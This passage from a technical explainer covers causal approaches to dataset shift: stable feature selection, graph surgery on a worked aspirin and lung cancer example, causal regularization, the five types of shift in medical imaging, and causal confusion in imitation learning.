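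The test can reject a set but can't prove that it is stable. An unstable set can pass when there is little data or the environments are similar. In a simulation where all the training environments had the same distribution, the search kept every feature. The search can exclude a feature only if a change appears in the training data, whereas a causal graph can also mark a mechanism that may change later.

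Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that, if a set Z is also stable in the target, predicting Y from Z minimizes the worst-case squared error over all targets that share P(Y | Z). The proof relies on the fact that, for any such target, there is another with the same joint distribution of Y and Z in which all the other features are independent of Y and Z. Using those features there cannot improve predictions and may make them worse.

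Their result for average error is weaker. They analyse a linear model in which one feature is an effect of the label, and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If the strength averages zero, a predictor using the stable set does at least as well on average as a pooled regression on all features. Otherwise, this is guaranteed only if the strength varies enough.

The researchers also tested the search on yeast, using 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 experiments that each deleted one gene. The task was to predict one gene's activity from ten others, in an experiment that deleted one of those ten. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the predicted one, and in 269 it was strongly correlated with it but not a cause. Pooled regression on all ten genes did well on the first group and badly on the second. Always predicting the average did comparatively well on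 the second group but not the first. The search for a stable set gave reasonable predictions in both. On a standard collection of school data, it did about as well as pooled regression, and the researchers suspect the environments differed too little for it to do better.

### Graph surgery on the aspirin example

Feature selection can fail even when the graph is correct. In the earlier lung cancer example, where prescription policy varies and the hospital does not record smoking, the only stable feature set is empty, so every patient would get the same predicted risk.

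Let T stand for lung cancer, C for chest pain, A for aspirin and K for smoking, so the arrows are K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C. Suppose half the patients smoke, and 18 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of the others have cancer, so the prevalence is 10 per cent. The probability of chest pain is:

| | Without aspirin | With aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| cancer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| no cancer | 0.2 | 0.05 |

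In the training hospital, doctors give aspirin to 80 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of the others. Aspirin is therefore evidence of smoking, and a model learns that 61 per cent of patients who take aspirin and have chest pain have cancer. In a hospital where the two prescription rates are swapped, the correct figure is 24 per cent.

The joint distribution of the recorded variables is

P(T, C, A) = Σ_k P(k) P(T | k) P(A | k) P(C | T, A).

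The only factor that differs between hospitals is P(A | k). Graph surgery, the method that Subbaswamy and colleagues propose, deletes it. This corresponds to the intervention do(A), which sets aspirin to the value the patient actually has and cuts all the arrows into it. Without this factor, the sum over k reduces to P(T), so

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) P(C | T, A),

where dividing by the sum over T turns the right side into a probability. Both factors come from ordinary records, and neither requires anyone to have recorded smoking. For patients with aspirin and chest pain, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.47 in both hospitals.

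| Patient | Correct risk, training hospital | Correct risk, rates swapped | Surgery, both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin and pain | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| aspirin, no pain | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| pain, no aspirin | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| neither | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The surgery estimate would be the correct risk in a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking, but it is not correct in either of the two hospitals. The model still uses aspirin to interpret chest pain, since pain despite aspirin is a stronger sign of cancer, but it no longer uses aspirin to infer whether a patient smokes.

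In the training hospital, the ordinary model has an average squared error of 0.074, compared with 0.078 for graph surgery and 0.090 for a model that uses only the prevalence. When the rates are swapped, the ordinary model's error rises to 0.087 and surgery's falls to 0.074. Across all possible prescription policies, the ordinary model's error ranges from 0.071 to 0.089 and surgery's from 0.073 to 0.079.

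These results assume there is no arrow from smoking to chest pain. But smoking also causes heart disease, which can cause chest pain. If we add the arrow, P(C | T, A) depends on which patients get aspirin, so the formula above is no longer stable, and the only stable prediction left is the prevalence.

### The general procedure

For an arbitrary graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues proceed as follows:

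1. Project out the hidden variables. If one recorded variable influences another only through hidden ones, draw a direct arrow between them. If two recorded variables have a hidden common cause, join them with a two-headed arrow. The aspirin graph becomes T → C ← A with T ↔ A.
2. Find the mutable variables M, which are those that S points at in the projected graph. If smoking habits differed between hospitals instead of prescriptions, S would point at a hidden variable, and the projection would make both aspirin and cancer mutable.
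3. For every subset Z of the other features, consider the distribution P(T | Z, do(M)).
4. Test whether this distribution is identifiable, meaning that the source data and the graph determine it. The ID algorithm, an earlier result in causal inference, either returns a formula or proves that none exists.
5. Estimate each formula with any suitable model and choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data.

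Every candidate is stable because do(M) cuts all the arrows that leave S. Since the search covers every subset, the procedure fails only if no stable surgery estimator exists. It always succeeds when a stable feature set exists, because any prediction from such a set can be rewritten as an interventional one.

P(recovery | do(drug)) is not identifiable in the earlier drug example, because severity influenced both treatment and recovery but wasn't recorded. Suppose 42 per cent of treated patients recover. The records would be the same whether 42 or 60 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone took the drug. P(recovery | do(drug)) is stable under a change in prescribing, but the hospital can't calculate it from these records.

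In other graphs, surgery succeeds even though no feature set is stable, including the empty one. Suppose smoking affects cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, a hidden gene influences both smoking and cancer, and smoking habits vary between environments. Surgery gives

P(cancer | tar, do(smoking)) = Σ_s P(cancer | tar, s) P(s),

where s runs over smokers and non-smokers. If 30 per cent of smokers with tar and 10 per cent of non-smokers with tar have cancer, and half the source population smokes, everyone with tar gets a risk of 20 per cent. In this graph, called the front-door graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery has the lowest possible worst-case squared error. Their sufficient conditions for this don't cover the aspirin example, because the prediction there is neither an ordinary conditional distribution nor independent of the mutable variable. They do prove that surgery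 is the best predictor among the stable conditional and interventional distributions.

The procedure can also intervene on the label, and must do so if the label's mechanism changes. In the aspirin graph this leaves only P(C | T, A), which the method rescales to sum to 1 across the values of T. Patients who take aspirin and have chest pain then get a cancer risk of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89. This estimate is the same at every hospital, but the calculation gives cancer and no cancer equal prior probability, so it greatly overstates the risk when the disease is rare. A hospital that knows its own prevalence could include it in the formula.

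### Simulations and bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested graph surgery on a linear version of the aspirin graph. In each of 500 runs, they drew the strengths of the arrows at random, mostly between −2 and 2, and tested the models in 100 environments where the influence of smoking on aspirin ranged from −100 to 100. Ordinary regression was more accurate near the training environments, but its error grew quickly in environments further away, while the error of graph surgery stayed the same.

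They also ran the search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues on data from ten environments. It should have returned the empty set, but in 70 per cent of runs it selected every feature, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression. When the mechanism of cancer varied instead, so that no stable feature set existed, surgery was again the only method that was consistently stable. Real prescription habits are unlikely to vary as much as they did in the test environments, so surgery probably helps less in practice than it did in the simulations.

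The second test used 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals over two years. The task was to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, how warm it felt, humidity and wind speed. The true graph is unknown, so the researchers assumed that the mechanisms of temperature, humidity and wind speed change with the season, and that hidden factors related to time act as confounders. Under these assumptions, no stable feature set exists. In each year, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth.

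They also included anchor regression, which penalizes errors that vary with a recorded source of the shift, here the season. It protects against shifts up to a size that the user chooses. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Target season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Search for a stable set | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
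| year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery was the most accurate method in three of the eight cases. Its average error was 34.7, slightly worse than the 33.9 of ordinary regression and the 33.5 of anchor regression, and it also had the highest single error in the table, 54.8. The search for a stable set did poorly, which fits the assumption that no such set exists. But if the season also changes how willing people are to cycle in the same weather, the mechanism that generates the label varies too, and this surgery estimator isn't stable.

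### Three levels of stable distribution

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria arrange predictors for specified mechanism changes in three levels in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (2019), later published in a journal as *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2022). They mark individual arrows, rather than whole mechanisms, as unstable and compare how precisely each level can remove those arrows.

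| Level | Form | What it removes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| conditional | P(Y \| Z) | whole paths, including their stable parts | the source data |
| interventional | P(Y \| Z, do(W)) | all arrows into W | identifiability |
| counterfactual | P(Y \| Z, the value W would have had if …) | single arrows | identifiability and assumptions about the form of the equations |

The levels are nested, so any stable distribution at one level can be rewritten at the next. If no stable conditional distribution exists, there may still be a stable interventional or counterfactual one.

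Recording another variable sometimes makes a conditional distribution stable. The paper describes a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. The hospital often sent patients with asthma directly to intensive care, so fewer of them died, and the model learned that asthma lowers the risk. This would be dangerous in a model that helps decide whom to admit. If the data had recorded intensive care, a model that conditioned on it would have been stable under a change in admission policy.

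The difference between interventions and counterfactuals matters when a variable has both stable and unstable incoming arrows. Suppose cancer causes weight loss by an amount that varies with screening policy, and unrecorded alcohol use affects both weight and cancer risk in the same way everywhere. The intervention do(weight loss) removes both arrows into weight loss, so weight loss no longer helps predict cancer. Using the counterfactual weight loss the patient would have had without cancer removes only the unstable arrow, so it still helps predict cancer through alcohol use. But a doctor could calculate this value only by already knowing whether the patient has cancer, so a counterfactual distribution can be stable and still be useless for prediction.

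Other counterfactuals are easy to calculate. In the linear aspirin model, the pain that a patient would have had without aspirin is C − λA, where C is the recorded pain, A is the recorded amount of aspirin, and λ is the effect of one unit of aspirin on pain, which is the same in every hospital. Predicting cancer from this corrected pain gives the same result as graph surgery.

### The price of stability

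A stable predictor ignores information that can be useful in a particular environment. In their paper on the three levels, Subbaswamy and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the difference between the predictor's error and the lowest possible error in that environment. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that a stable predictor has the same error in every environment. The best stable predictor has no regret in an environment where the unstable arrows have no effect. With a single unstable arrow that the ideal predictor can use, the ideal error falls towards zero as the arrow gets stronger, so the stable predictor's regret grows.

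Whether a stable model is worthwhile depends on how much environments vary. In one simulation, the unstable arrow had a strength of 5 in training, and its strength in new environments followed a normal distribution centered on 5. The model that used all features had lower average regret than the stable model when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher at every standard deviation tested.

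They then considered a compromise that starts from the stable predictor and adds unstable features as long as doing so lowers the expected error over the assumed range of environments. This improves average performance, but the compromise had the same poor worst case as the model with all features until the standard deviation reached about 3.3.

The bike data show the same trade-off with nonlinear models. The researchers trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on one season at a time and tested them on the other three. One model used all the features, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which the search by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had selected as stable.

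| Mean squared error | All features | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| source season, median | 37 | 41 |
| target seasons, mean | 51 | 58 |
| target seasons, highest minus lowest | 105 | 35 |

The unstable model was better on average, even in new seasons, but its errors varied three times as widely. The comparison was also slightly biased toward the stable model, because the search had used held-out data from all the seasons, including the target seasons. A bike company that can tolerate an occasional bad forecast would probably prefer to use all the features. A hospital might accept a higher average error to avoid a model that fails badly at one site.

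### Causal regularization

An engineer who expects moderate shifts can also choose a model between the two extremes. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use two labelled environments and a linear model with coefficients β. Writing R₁ and R₂ for its average squared errors in the two environments, they minimize

½ [R₁(β) + R₂(β)] + (γ/2) D(β).

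The penalty D(β) measures the distance from β*, the coefficients at which the difference R₁ − R₂ is stationary, so that a small change in the coefficients affects both errors equally. With one feature,

β* = (E₁[XY] − E₂[XY]) / (E₁[X²] − E₂[X²]),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages in the two environments. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and β approaches β* as γ grows.

For example, suppose X := H + U_X and Y := X + H + U_Y, where H is a hidden confounder and H, U_X and U_Y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. In the first environment, E[X²] = 2 and E[XY] = 3. In the second, an intervention adds independent noise with variance 2 to X, so E[X²] = 4 and E[XY] = 5. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives 8/6 ≈ 1.33, because the coefficient includes part of the confounder's effect. The limit β* is (5 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1, and γ = 3 gives a coefficient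 of 1.17.

The method's objective equals the model's largest error over a class of environments. The class contains every distribution whose averages of squares and products stay within a bound, and γ sets how far the bound extends in the directions in which the two training environments differ. The result holds without a causal graph, even if the true relationship isn't linear. But the method protects only against larger versions of differences already in the training data, whereas graph surgery can protect against a change that hasn't been observed.

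The stable limit doesn't always equal the causal coefficients. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the second environment also shifts Y directly. The causal coefficients are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the limit is 0.44 and −0.92, because X₂ carries information about the shift in Y. The limit equals the causal coefficients if the average of Y given its direct causes and the average product of each feature with the remaining error both stay the same across environments, and the environments differ in every direction of the feature space.

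Berarducci and colleagues applied the method to gene activity in a human retinal cell line. They predicted one gene from nine others, training on 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention and 1,120 cells with interventions on four of the nine predictors. They tested on 417 interventions that were not in the training data. Ordinary least squares had the lower error for about 75 per cent of them, usually by a small margin, while regularization had the lower error by a larger margin for a few. With only 100 training cells from each environment, regularization had the lower error for 77 per cent.

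The researchers attribute the first result partly to the many test environments that resembled the training data, where protecting against shifts lowers accuracy and brings little benefit. They chose γ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, but they used the distance D from the stable limit as the criterion instead of the prediction error. The procedure therefore doesn't balance stability against average accuracy, and an engineer who cares about both still has to judge how large the shifts will be.

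## Medical imaging: five named shifts and how to recognize them

Graph surgery only works if the engineer knows which mechanisms may change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) divides dataset shift into five types according to which mechanism differs between the training and test data.

### Anatomy as a separate variable

The scan example had two variables, the disease Y and the scan X. Castro and colleagues add a third, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of the anatomy (Z → X), and hospitals may measure it differently.

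The position of Y depends on the task. If a disease changes the anatomy, the graph is Y → Z → X and the task is anticausal:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) P(Z | Y) P(X | Z).

If someone produces the label by looking at the image, the graph is Z → X → Y and the task is causal:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) P(X | Z) P(Y | X).

The two factorizations share the factor P(X | Z), so together they have five distinct factors. Each factor that can change gives one type of shift.

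Without Z, we couldn't tell some of these types apart. Suppose the scan's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The hospital may have bought a worse scanner, which changes P(X | Z), or patients may be coming in earlier with smaller tumours, which changes P(Z | Y). Both events change P(X | Y), so both are conditional shifts. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, uses that broad category both for differences between scanners and for differences between patient groups. The remedies differ, because image processing may compensate for a worse scanner but can't reveal a tumour too small to appear on the scan.

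| Shift | What changes | Direction | Example | Is P(Y \| X) stable? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| population | P(Z) | causal | patients are older | yes | often none needed; importance weights if the model is too simple |
| annotation | P(Y \| X) | causal | trainees label the images instead of senior radiologists | no | label some or all of the images again |
| prevalence | P(Y) | anticausal | the disease becomes more common | no | prior correction |
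| manifestation | P(Z \| Y) | anticausal | the same disease affects the anatomy differently | no | none without strong assumptions |
| acquisition | P(X \| Z) | either | a new scanner or imaging protocol | only in causal tasks | make the images more alike |

These types correspond roughly to covariate shift, concept shift, label shift, conditional shift and Storkey's "domain shift".

Acquisition shift amounts to covariate shift in causal tasks and to conditional shift in anticausal ones. In a causal task such as predicting a radiologist's response to an image, the response doesn't depend on which scanner produced the image, but the model can still fail if the new images are unlike any in its training data.

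To correct acquisition shift, engineers usually align the images, resample them to a common resolution and normalize their brightness. More complex methods learn representations that look the same for every scanner. Castro and colleagues warn that these methods can do harm if the prevalence also differs, for the reason given earlier in the discussion of matched features.

Prevalence shift affects more than the model's probabilities. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, lists three stages where it matters: recalibrating the model, choosing the threshold for a positive result and measuring performance.

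Population shift applies only to causal tasks, so if the task is anticausal, a change in patients' ages doesn't fit a single category in the table. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Ageing makes the disease more likely and also shrinks healthy brains in a similar way to the disease. An older population therefore causes both a prevalence shift and a manifestation shift. When the researchers trained a neural network without accounting for age, it was less accurate for healthy people aged 80 to 90 than for other groups.

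### Would editing the image have changed the label?

To find the causal direction, Castro and colleagues propose imagining that someone digitally edited the image before it was labeled. If the label could then have been different, the image causes the label.

The first example is a model that classifies skin lesions from magnified photographs. The labels come from biopsies, in which a laboratory examines a tissue sample for melanoma, a skin cancer. Editing the photograph would not change the laboratory's result, so the task is anticausal. But if a dermatologist labels the same photographs "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking at them, editing a photograph could change its label, so the task is causal.

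The source of the label therefore determines which correction a model needs. If melanoma is twice as common at a new clinic, a model trained on biopsy results needs its prior corrected for the new prevalence. That correction is unnecessary for a model that predicts the dermatologist's labels, provided the dermatologist judges only the photograph. The model would then repeat the dermatologist's errors at the new clinic just as it did at the old one.

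The biopsy dataset also has selection by X, because doctors only order biopsies of lesions that look suspicious. The dataset therefore doesn't represent skin lesions in general.

In the second example, a model learns to outline prostate tumours on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans so that doctors can plan radiotherapy. Specialists draw the training contours by hand. Editing a scan would change the contours they draw, but not the reverse, so the task is causal. Castro and colleagues conclude that scans without contours probably can't fundamentally improve such a model, since they contain no information about how people draw. They acknowledge that nobody had tested this systematically in medical imaging, and that these scans can still help an imperfect model by reducing its variance.

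Specialists may also know the grade of the tumour, which influences how they draw its boundary. Castro and colleagues would add an arrow from the cancer to the contour and still class the task as causal. With that arrow, however, if the scanner changes, conditioning on the image opens the path S → X ← Z ← cancer → Y, so P(Y | X) is not stable unless the model also receives the information about the cancer that the specialists used.

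Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. A radiologist writes the report after looking at the image, which suggests a causal task. But the radiologist may also have seen blood tests that influenced the conclusion more than the image did, so editing a shadow out of a chest X-ray might change the report for one patient and not for another. An expert's labels may also agree so closely with biopsies that one could treat them as a record of the disease itself, which would make the task anticausal. Castro and colleagues say there may not always be one correct answer, and researchers should state which assumption they made.

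Software that extracts labels from reports can introduce further errors. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, imagine a language model that reads English reports better than Spanish ones. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia at both an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking hospital, but the model misses half the cases in the Spanish reports. Only 10 per cent of the Spanish-speaking hospital's patients then get the label. An image classifier that recognizes that hospital's scanner would learn to halve its risk estimates for patients there.

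These errors don't quite fit Castro and colleagues' definition of annotation shift, because the image need not cause the label. Jones and colleagues instead treat the recorded label as an imperfect proxy for a hidden condition that also affects the image. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a student thesis (Ianatchkova, 2026), defines annotation shift as a change in the distribution of assigned labels given the patient's true state. By that definition, the missed pneumonia cases are an annotation shift.

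### When image quality seems to predict cancer

Two shifts together can create a spurious correlation. Castro and colleagues imagine a research dataset of mostly younger men, scanned with a powerful 3-tesla MRI machine. The model is meant for ordinary clinics, which have 1.5-tesla machines and older patients. The site influences both image quality and age, and age influences cancer risk:

image quality ← site → age → cancer.

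Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn to predict cancer from image quality. This requires training data from both kinds of site, because data from only one would not link image quality to age through the site.

Suppose the training data include equal numbers of patients from a research hospital, where 10 per cent have cancer, and a clinic, where 30 per cent do. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as in the original scan example, patients with the sign have a 50 per cent risk if their images are sharp and a 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79 per cent risk if they are less sharp. If the clinic then buys a 3-tesla machine, the model will estimate a 50 per cent risk for the clinic's patients with the sign, although their risk is still 79 per cent.

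Castro and colleagues recommend including age as an input when age distributions differ between sites. If age is the only reason the clinic has more cancer, a model given age does not need to use image quality as a substitute for it.

### Breast masses at three sites

Later researchers have used the five types to examine why models perform worse at new sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested IAIA-BL, a neural network trained on 516 images of breast masses from Duke University. The network classifies the edge of a mass, or margin, by comparing the mass with training examples. It then uses the margin to predict whether the mass is malignant, because spiky ("spiculated") margins often indicate cancer. The external test data came from Emory University and iCAD, a maker of cancer-detection software.

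| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| malignant cases | 36 of 78 | 27 of 103 | 447 of 449 |
| scanner manufacturers | mostly GE, some Hologic | only Hologic | GE, Hologic and Siemens |
| margin labels | one radiologist | several radiologists, during screening | several radiologists, only "spiculated" or "non-spiculated" |
| margin AUC | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| malignant cases that IAIA-BL flagged | 30 of 36 | 26 of 27 | 398 of 447 |
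| benign cases that IAIA-BL flagged | 18 of 42 | 65 of 76 | 2 of 2 |

The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At iCAD, the margin AUC covers only spiculated margins.

Moffett and colleagues found evidence or a plausible case for all five shifts. All five can occur because the model predicts two labels with different causal directions. Radiologists judge the margin from the image, so population and annotation shift apply to it. The malignancy label comes from biopsies, so prevalence and manifestation shift apply to that one. Acquisition shift can affect both.

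The largest difference in the table is the share of malignant cases, which is 99.6 per cent in iCAD's data. iCAD prepared its data for cancer detection and outlined almost only malignant masses, and the study could use only outlined masses. The share is therefore mainly a result of selection by Y, and we can infer little about the patients from it. Correcting the prior from Duke's test set to iCAD's would multiply the odds of cancer by about 260. This would suit the iCAD dataset, but it would raise a 10 per cent risk to 97 per cent, which would be absurd in a clinic.

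Prevalence shift also can't explain the errors at Emory. If only P(Y) had changed, the model would have flagged the same share of benign masses at both hospitals, apart from chance. The share rose from 43 to 86 per cent. For the two comparison models, it rose from 19 to 54 per cent and from 17 to 57 per cent. The distribution of images from benign masses must therefore have changed. The change could have come from the scanners, the software that prepared the images, the patients or the looser boxes that Emory's radiologists drew around the masses, and the study wasn't designed to separate these causes.

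IAIA-BL's AUC for predicting malignancy fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, with overlapping confidence intervals, although the paper also gives 0.84 for Emory in one place. Its margin AUC fell much more, but part of that drop may be due to the labels rather than the model, because radiologists often disagree about margins. Moffett and colleagues therefore consider the malignancy results more reliable.

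At least 92 per cent of IAIA-BL's strongest activation, which indicates the parts of the image the model used, was inside the marked region at every site. Its accuracy still fell, but its errors probably didn't come from spurious cues in the background. A model can attend to the right part of an image and still fail because that part looks different or because someone labelled it differently.

### Identifying the type automatically

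A hospital that already uses a model may have no labels for its new images, since biopsy results can take weeks. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a method that needs only the images and the model. It compares the new images with a reference set that represents the data on which the model was validated:

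1. Test whether the distribution of the model's outputs has changed. Also test whether the images' representations have changed, using the maximum mean discrepancy. The representations come from a network trained without labels, which captures general features of an image and not just those relevant to one disease.
2. If either test finds a difference, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, and resample the reference set to match it.
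3. Compare the representations again. If the difference has disappeared, report a prevalence shift.
4. If it remains, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both a prevalence shift and a covariate shift. Otherwise, report only a covariate shift.

"Covariate shift" here means any change in how the images look, whether from the scanner or the patients, which is broader than the usual sense. The preprint states that P(Y | X) stays the same under prevalence shift. Roschewitz and colleagues correct this to P(X | Y) in their reply to the reviewers of the 2025 conference version.

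The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Shifts were created by changing the mix of diagnoses, sexes, scanners or data sources in the test set, and 200 samples were drawn for each setting. The method correctly identified a prevalence shift 85 per cent of the time on average with 500 new images, and 95 per cent with 1,000. It correctly identified changes of scanner or data source alone 89 per cent of the time with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. It recognized a combination of prevalence and covariate shift 85 per cent of the time with 1,000 images.

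The method needs both tests because each misses shifts that the other detects. With 250 mammogram examinations, the test on the model's outputs detected only 25 per cent of scanner changes, while tests on representations from trained networks detected at least 80 per cent. For prevalence shifts, the test on outputs was clearly better.

One reviewer pointed out that the study didn't test whether knowing the type of shift leads to better corrections. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the wrong correction can make a model worse, for example if a hospital applies a prior correction after changing scanners.

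### What images and metadata can't settle

It is often easy to detect that two sets of images differ, but harder to find the cause. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how a classifier can learn to identify which dataset an X-ray comes from, partly from traces of the equipment and processing.

In steps 2 and 3, Roschewitz and colleagues effectively test whether label shift alone could explain the new images. A different mechanism can pass this test. Suppose patients start coming in earlier, and half of the tumours are now too small to affect the scan, so those patients' images look like images of healthy people. The new images are then distributed exactly as they would be if the prevalence had halved, and the method would report a prevalence shift. The prior correction would then lower everyone's estimated risk even though the disease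 is as common as before.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish population shift from acquisition shift. Existing test collections often contain both. For example, Roschewitz and colleagues simulated acquisition shift by changing the mix of three retina datasets from different countries. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses the same three sources and lists scanner, prevalence and population shift for them. A method could therefore detect the simulated acquisition shift partly from differences between the patients.

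Metadata such as the scanner model and the patient's age can help identify a shift, but it doesn't show whether disease prevalence has changed. A hospital can also only monitor what it records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study, found considerably lower performance on poor-quality images and on patients with other illnesses. Hospitals may not routinely record either.

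Annotation shift, like other changes in the label's mechanism, can be invisible in the images. Asking annotators from both hospitals to label the same images would reveal it. Scanning the same people on two machines keeps the anatomy fixed, so any systematic difference between the images comes from acquisition. Detecting a manifestation shift requires confirmed diagnoses as well as comparable scanners.

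Even labels and metadata together may not show which correlations a model should use. Jones and colleagues compare two datasets in which a disease is more common in one group of patients. In the first, Alzheimer's disease is more common among older people because age is a real risk factor. In the second, the prevalence of a skin disease differs between racial groups because they have unequal access to the clinics that supplied the data. The two causal structures can produce identical data, but they call for different models. A model for Alzheimer's disease should use information about age, and its predictions would be worse without it. A skin model that uses race would be miscalibrated wherever access is more equal.

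## Causal confusion in imitation learning: the policy causes its own shift

A model that steers a car affects what its cameras record next, so it can cause a dataset shift by itself. This differs from a diagnostic model, which usually has no effect on the scanner or on who comes to the hospital.

Engineers often train such models by imitation learning, using records of an expert doing the task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The features Xₜ are the observation at time step t, such as a camera image, and the label Yₜ is the expert's action, such as braking. The trained model, called a policy, then chooses the actions itself.

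Let Aₜ be the action that the car actually carries out. While the expert drives, the graph is

Xₜ₋₁ → Yₜ₋₁ → Aₜ₋₁ → Xₜ → Yₜ,

with a further arrow Xₜ₋₁ → Xₜ because the road looks much the same from one moment to the next. The observation may also show the previous action directly, for example through a light on the dashboard.

Once the learned policy π is driving, Yₜ is still the action the expert would have chosen, but the car no longer follows it. The assignment Aₜ := Yₜ becomes Aₜ := π(Xₜ), so the environment node S points to every Aₜ. Because observations are effects of earlier actions, their distribution changes too, unless the policy always agrees with the expert.

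### How small errors compound

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states in the demonstrations. Until its first mistake, the policy's run looks exactly like one of the expert's. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate on the demonstrations at that step. After the mistake, the car may be in a place where the expert never went and the policy has no relevant training. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T. Since the εₜ average to ε,

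extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ T = T²ε.

For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the average total cost is 0.1 if mistakes are isolated and about 5 if the car never recovers from a mistake. Doubling the length of the drive raises these figures to 0.2 and about 19. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that on some problems the cost grows with the square of the number of steps.

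They also give a better bound, uTε, for a policy whose error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself. The term u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small on a wide, empty road and can be as large as T beside a cliff.

Their algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) looks for such a policy:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
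2. Let the policy drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it and return to step 2.

This means collecting labels from the target environment, and it takes several rounds because the target changes with the policy. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural network training generally doesn't satisfy. The expert's task in DAgger is also difficult, because the expert has to give the right steering angle for a car that somebody else is steering.

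### When more information makes imitation worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) begins with two imaginary driving policies. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. Causal confusion is this reliance on correlates of the expert's action instead of its causes.

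A simple example shows why a policy trained by imitation can learn to copy the light. Suppose there is a hazard in 20 per cent of time steps, and the expert brakes exactly when there is one. A hazard continues into the next step with probability 0.9, and a clear road stays clear with probability 0.975. The light shows the previous action, so copying it matches the expert in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 96 per cent of steps. When the copying policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes. It misses every hazard and is therefore wrong in 20 per cent of steps.

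De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to the observation, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the other version, they replaced the number with random noise or left the screen unchanged. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

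All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they scored fewer points than the others despite a lower held-out loss.

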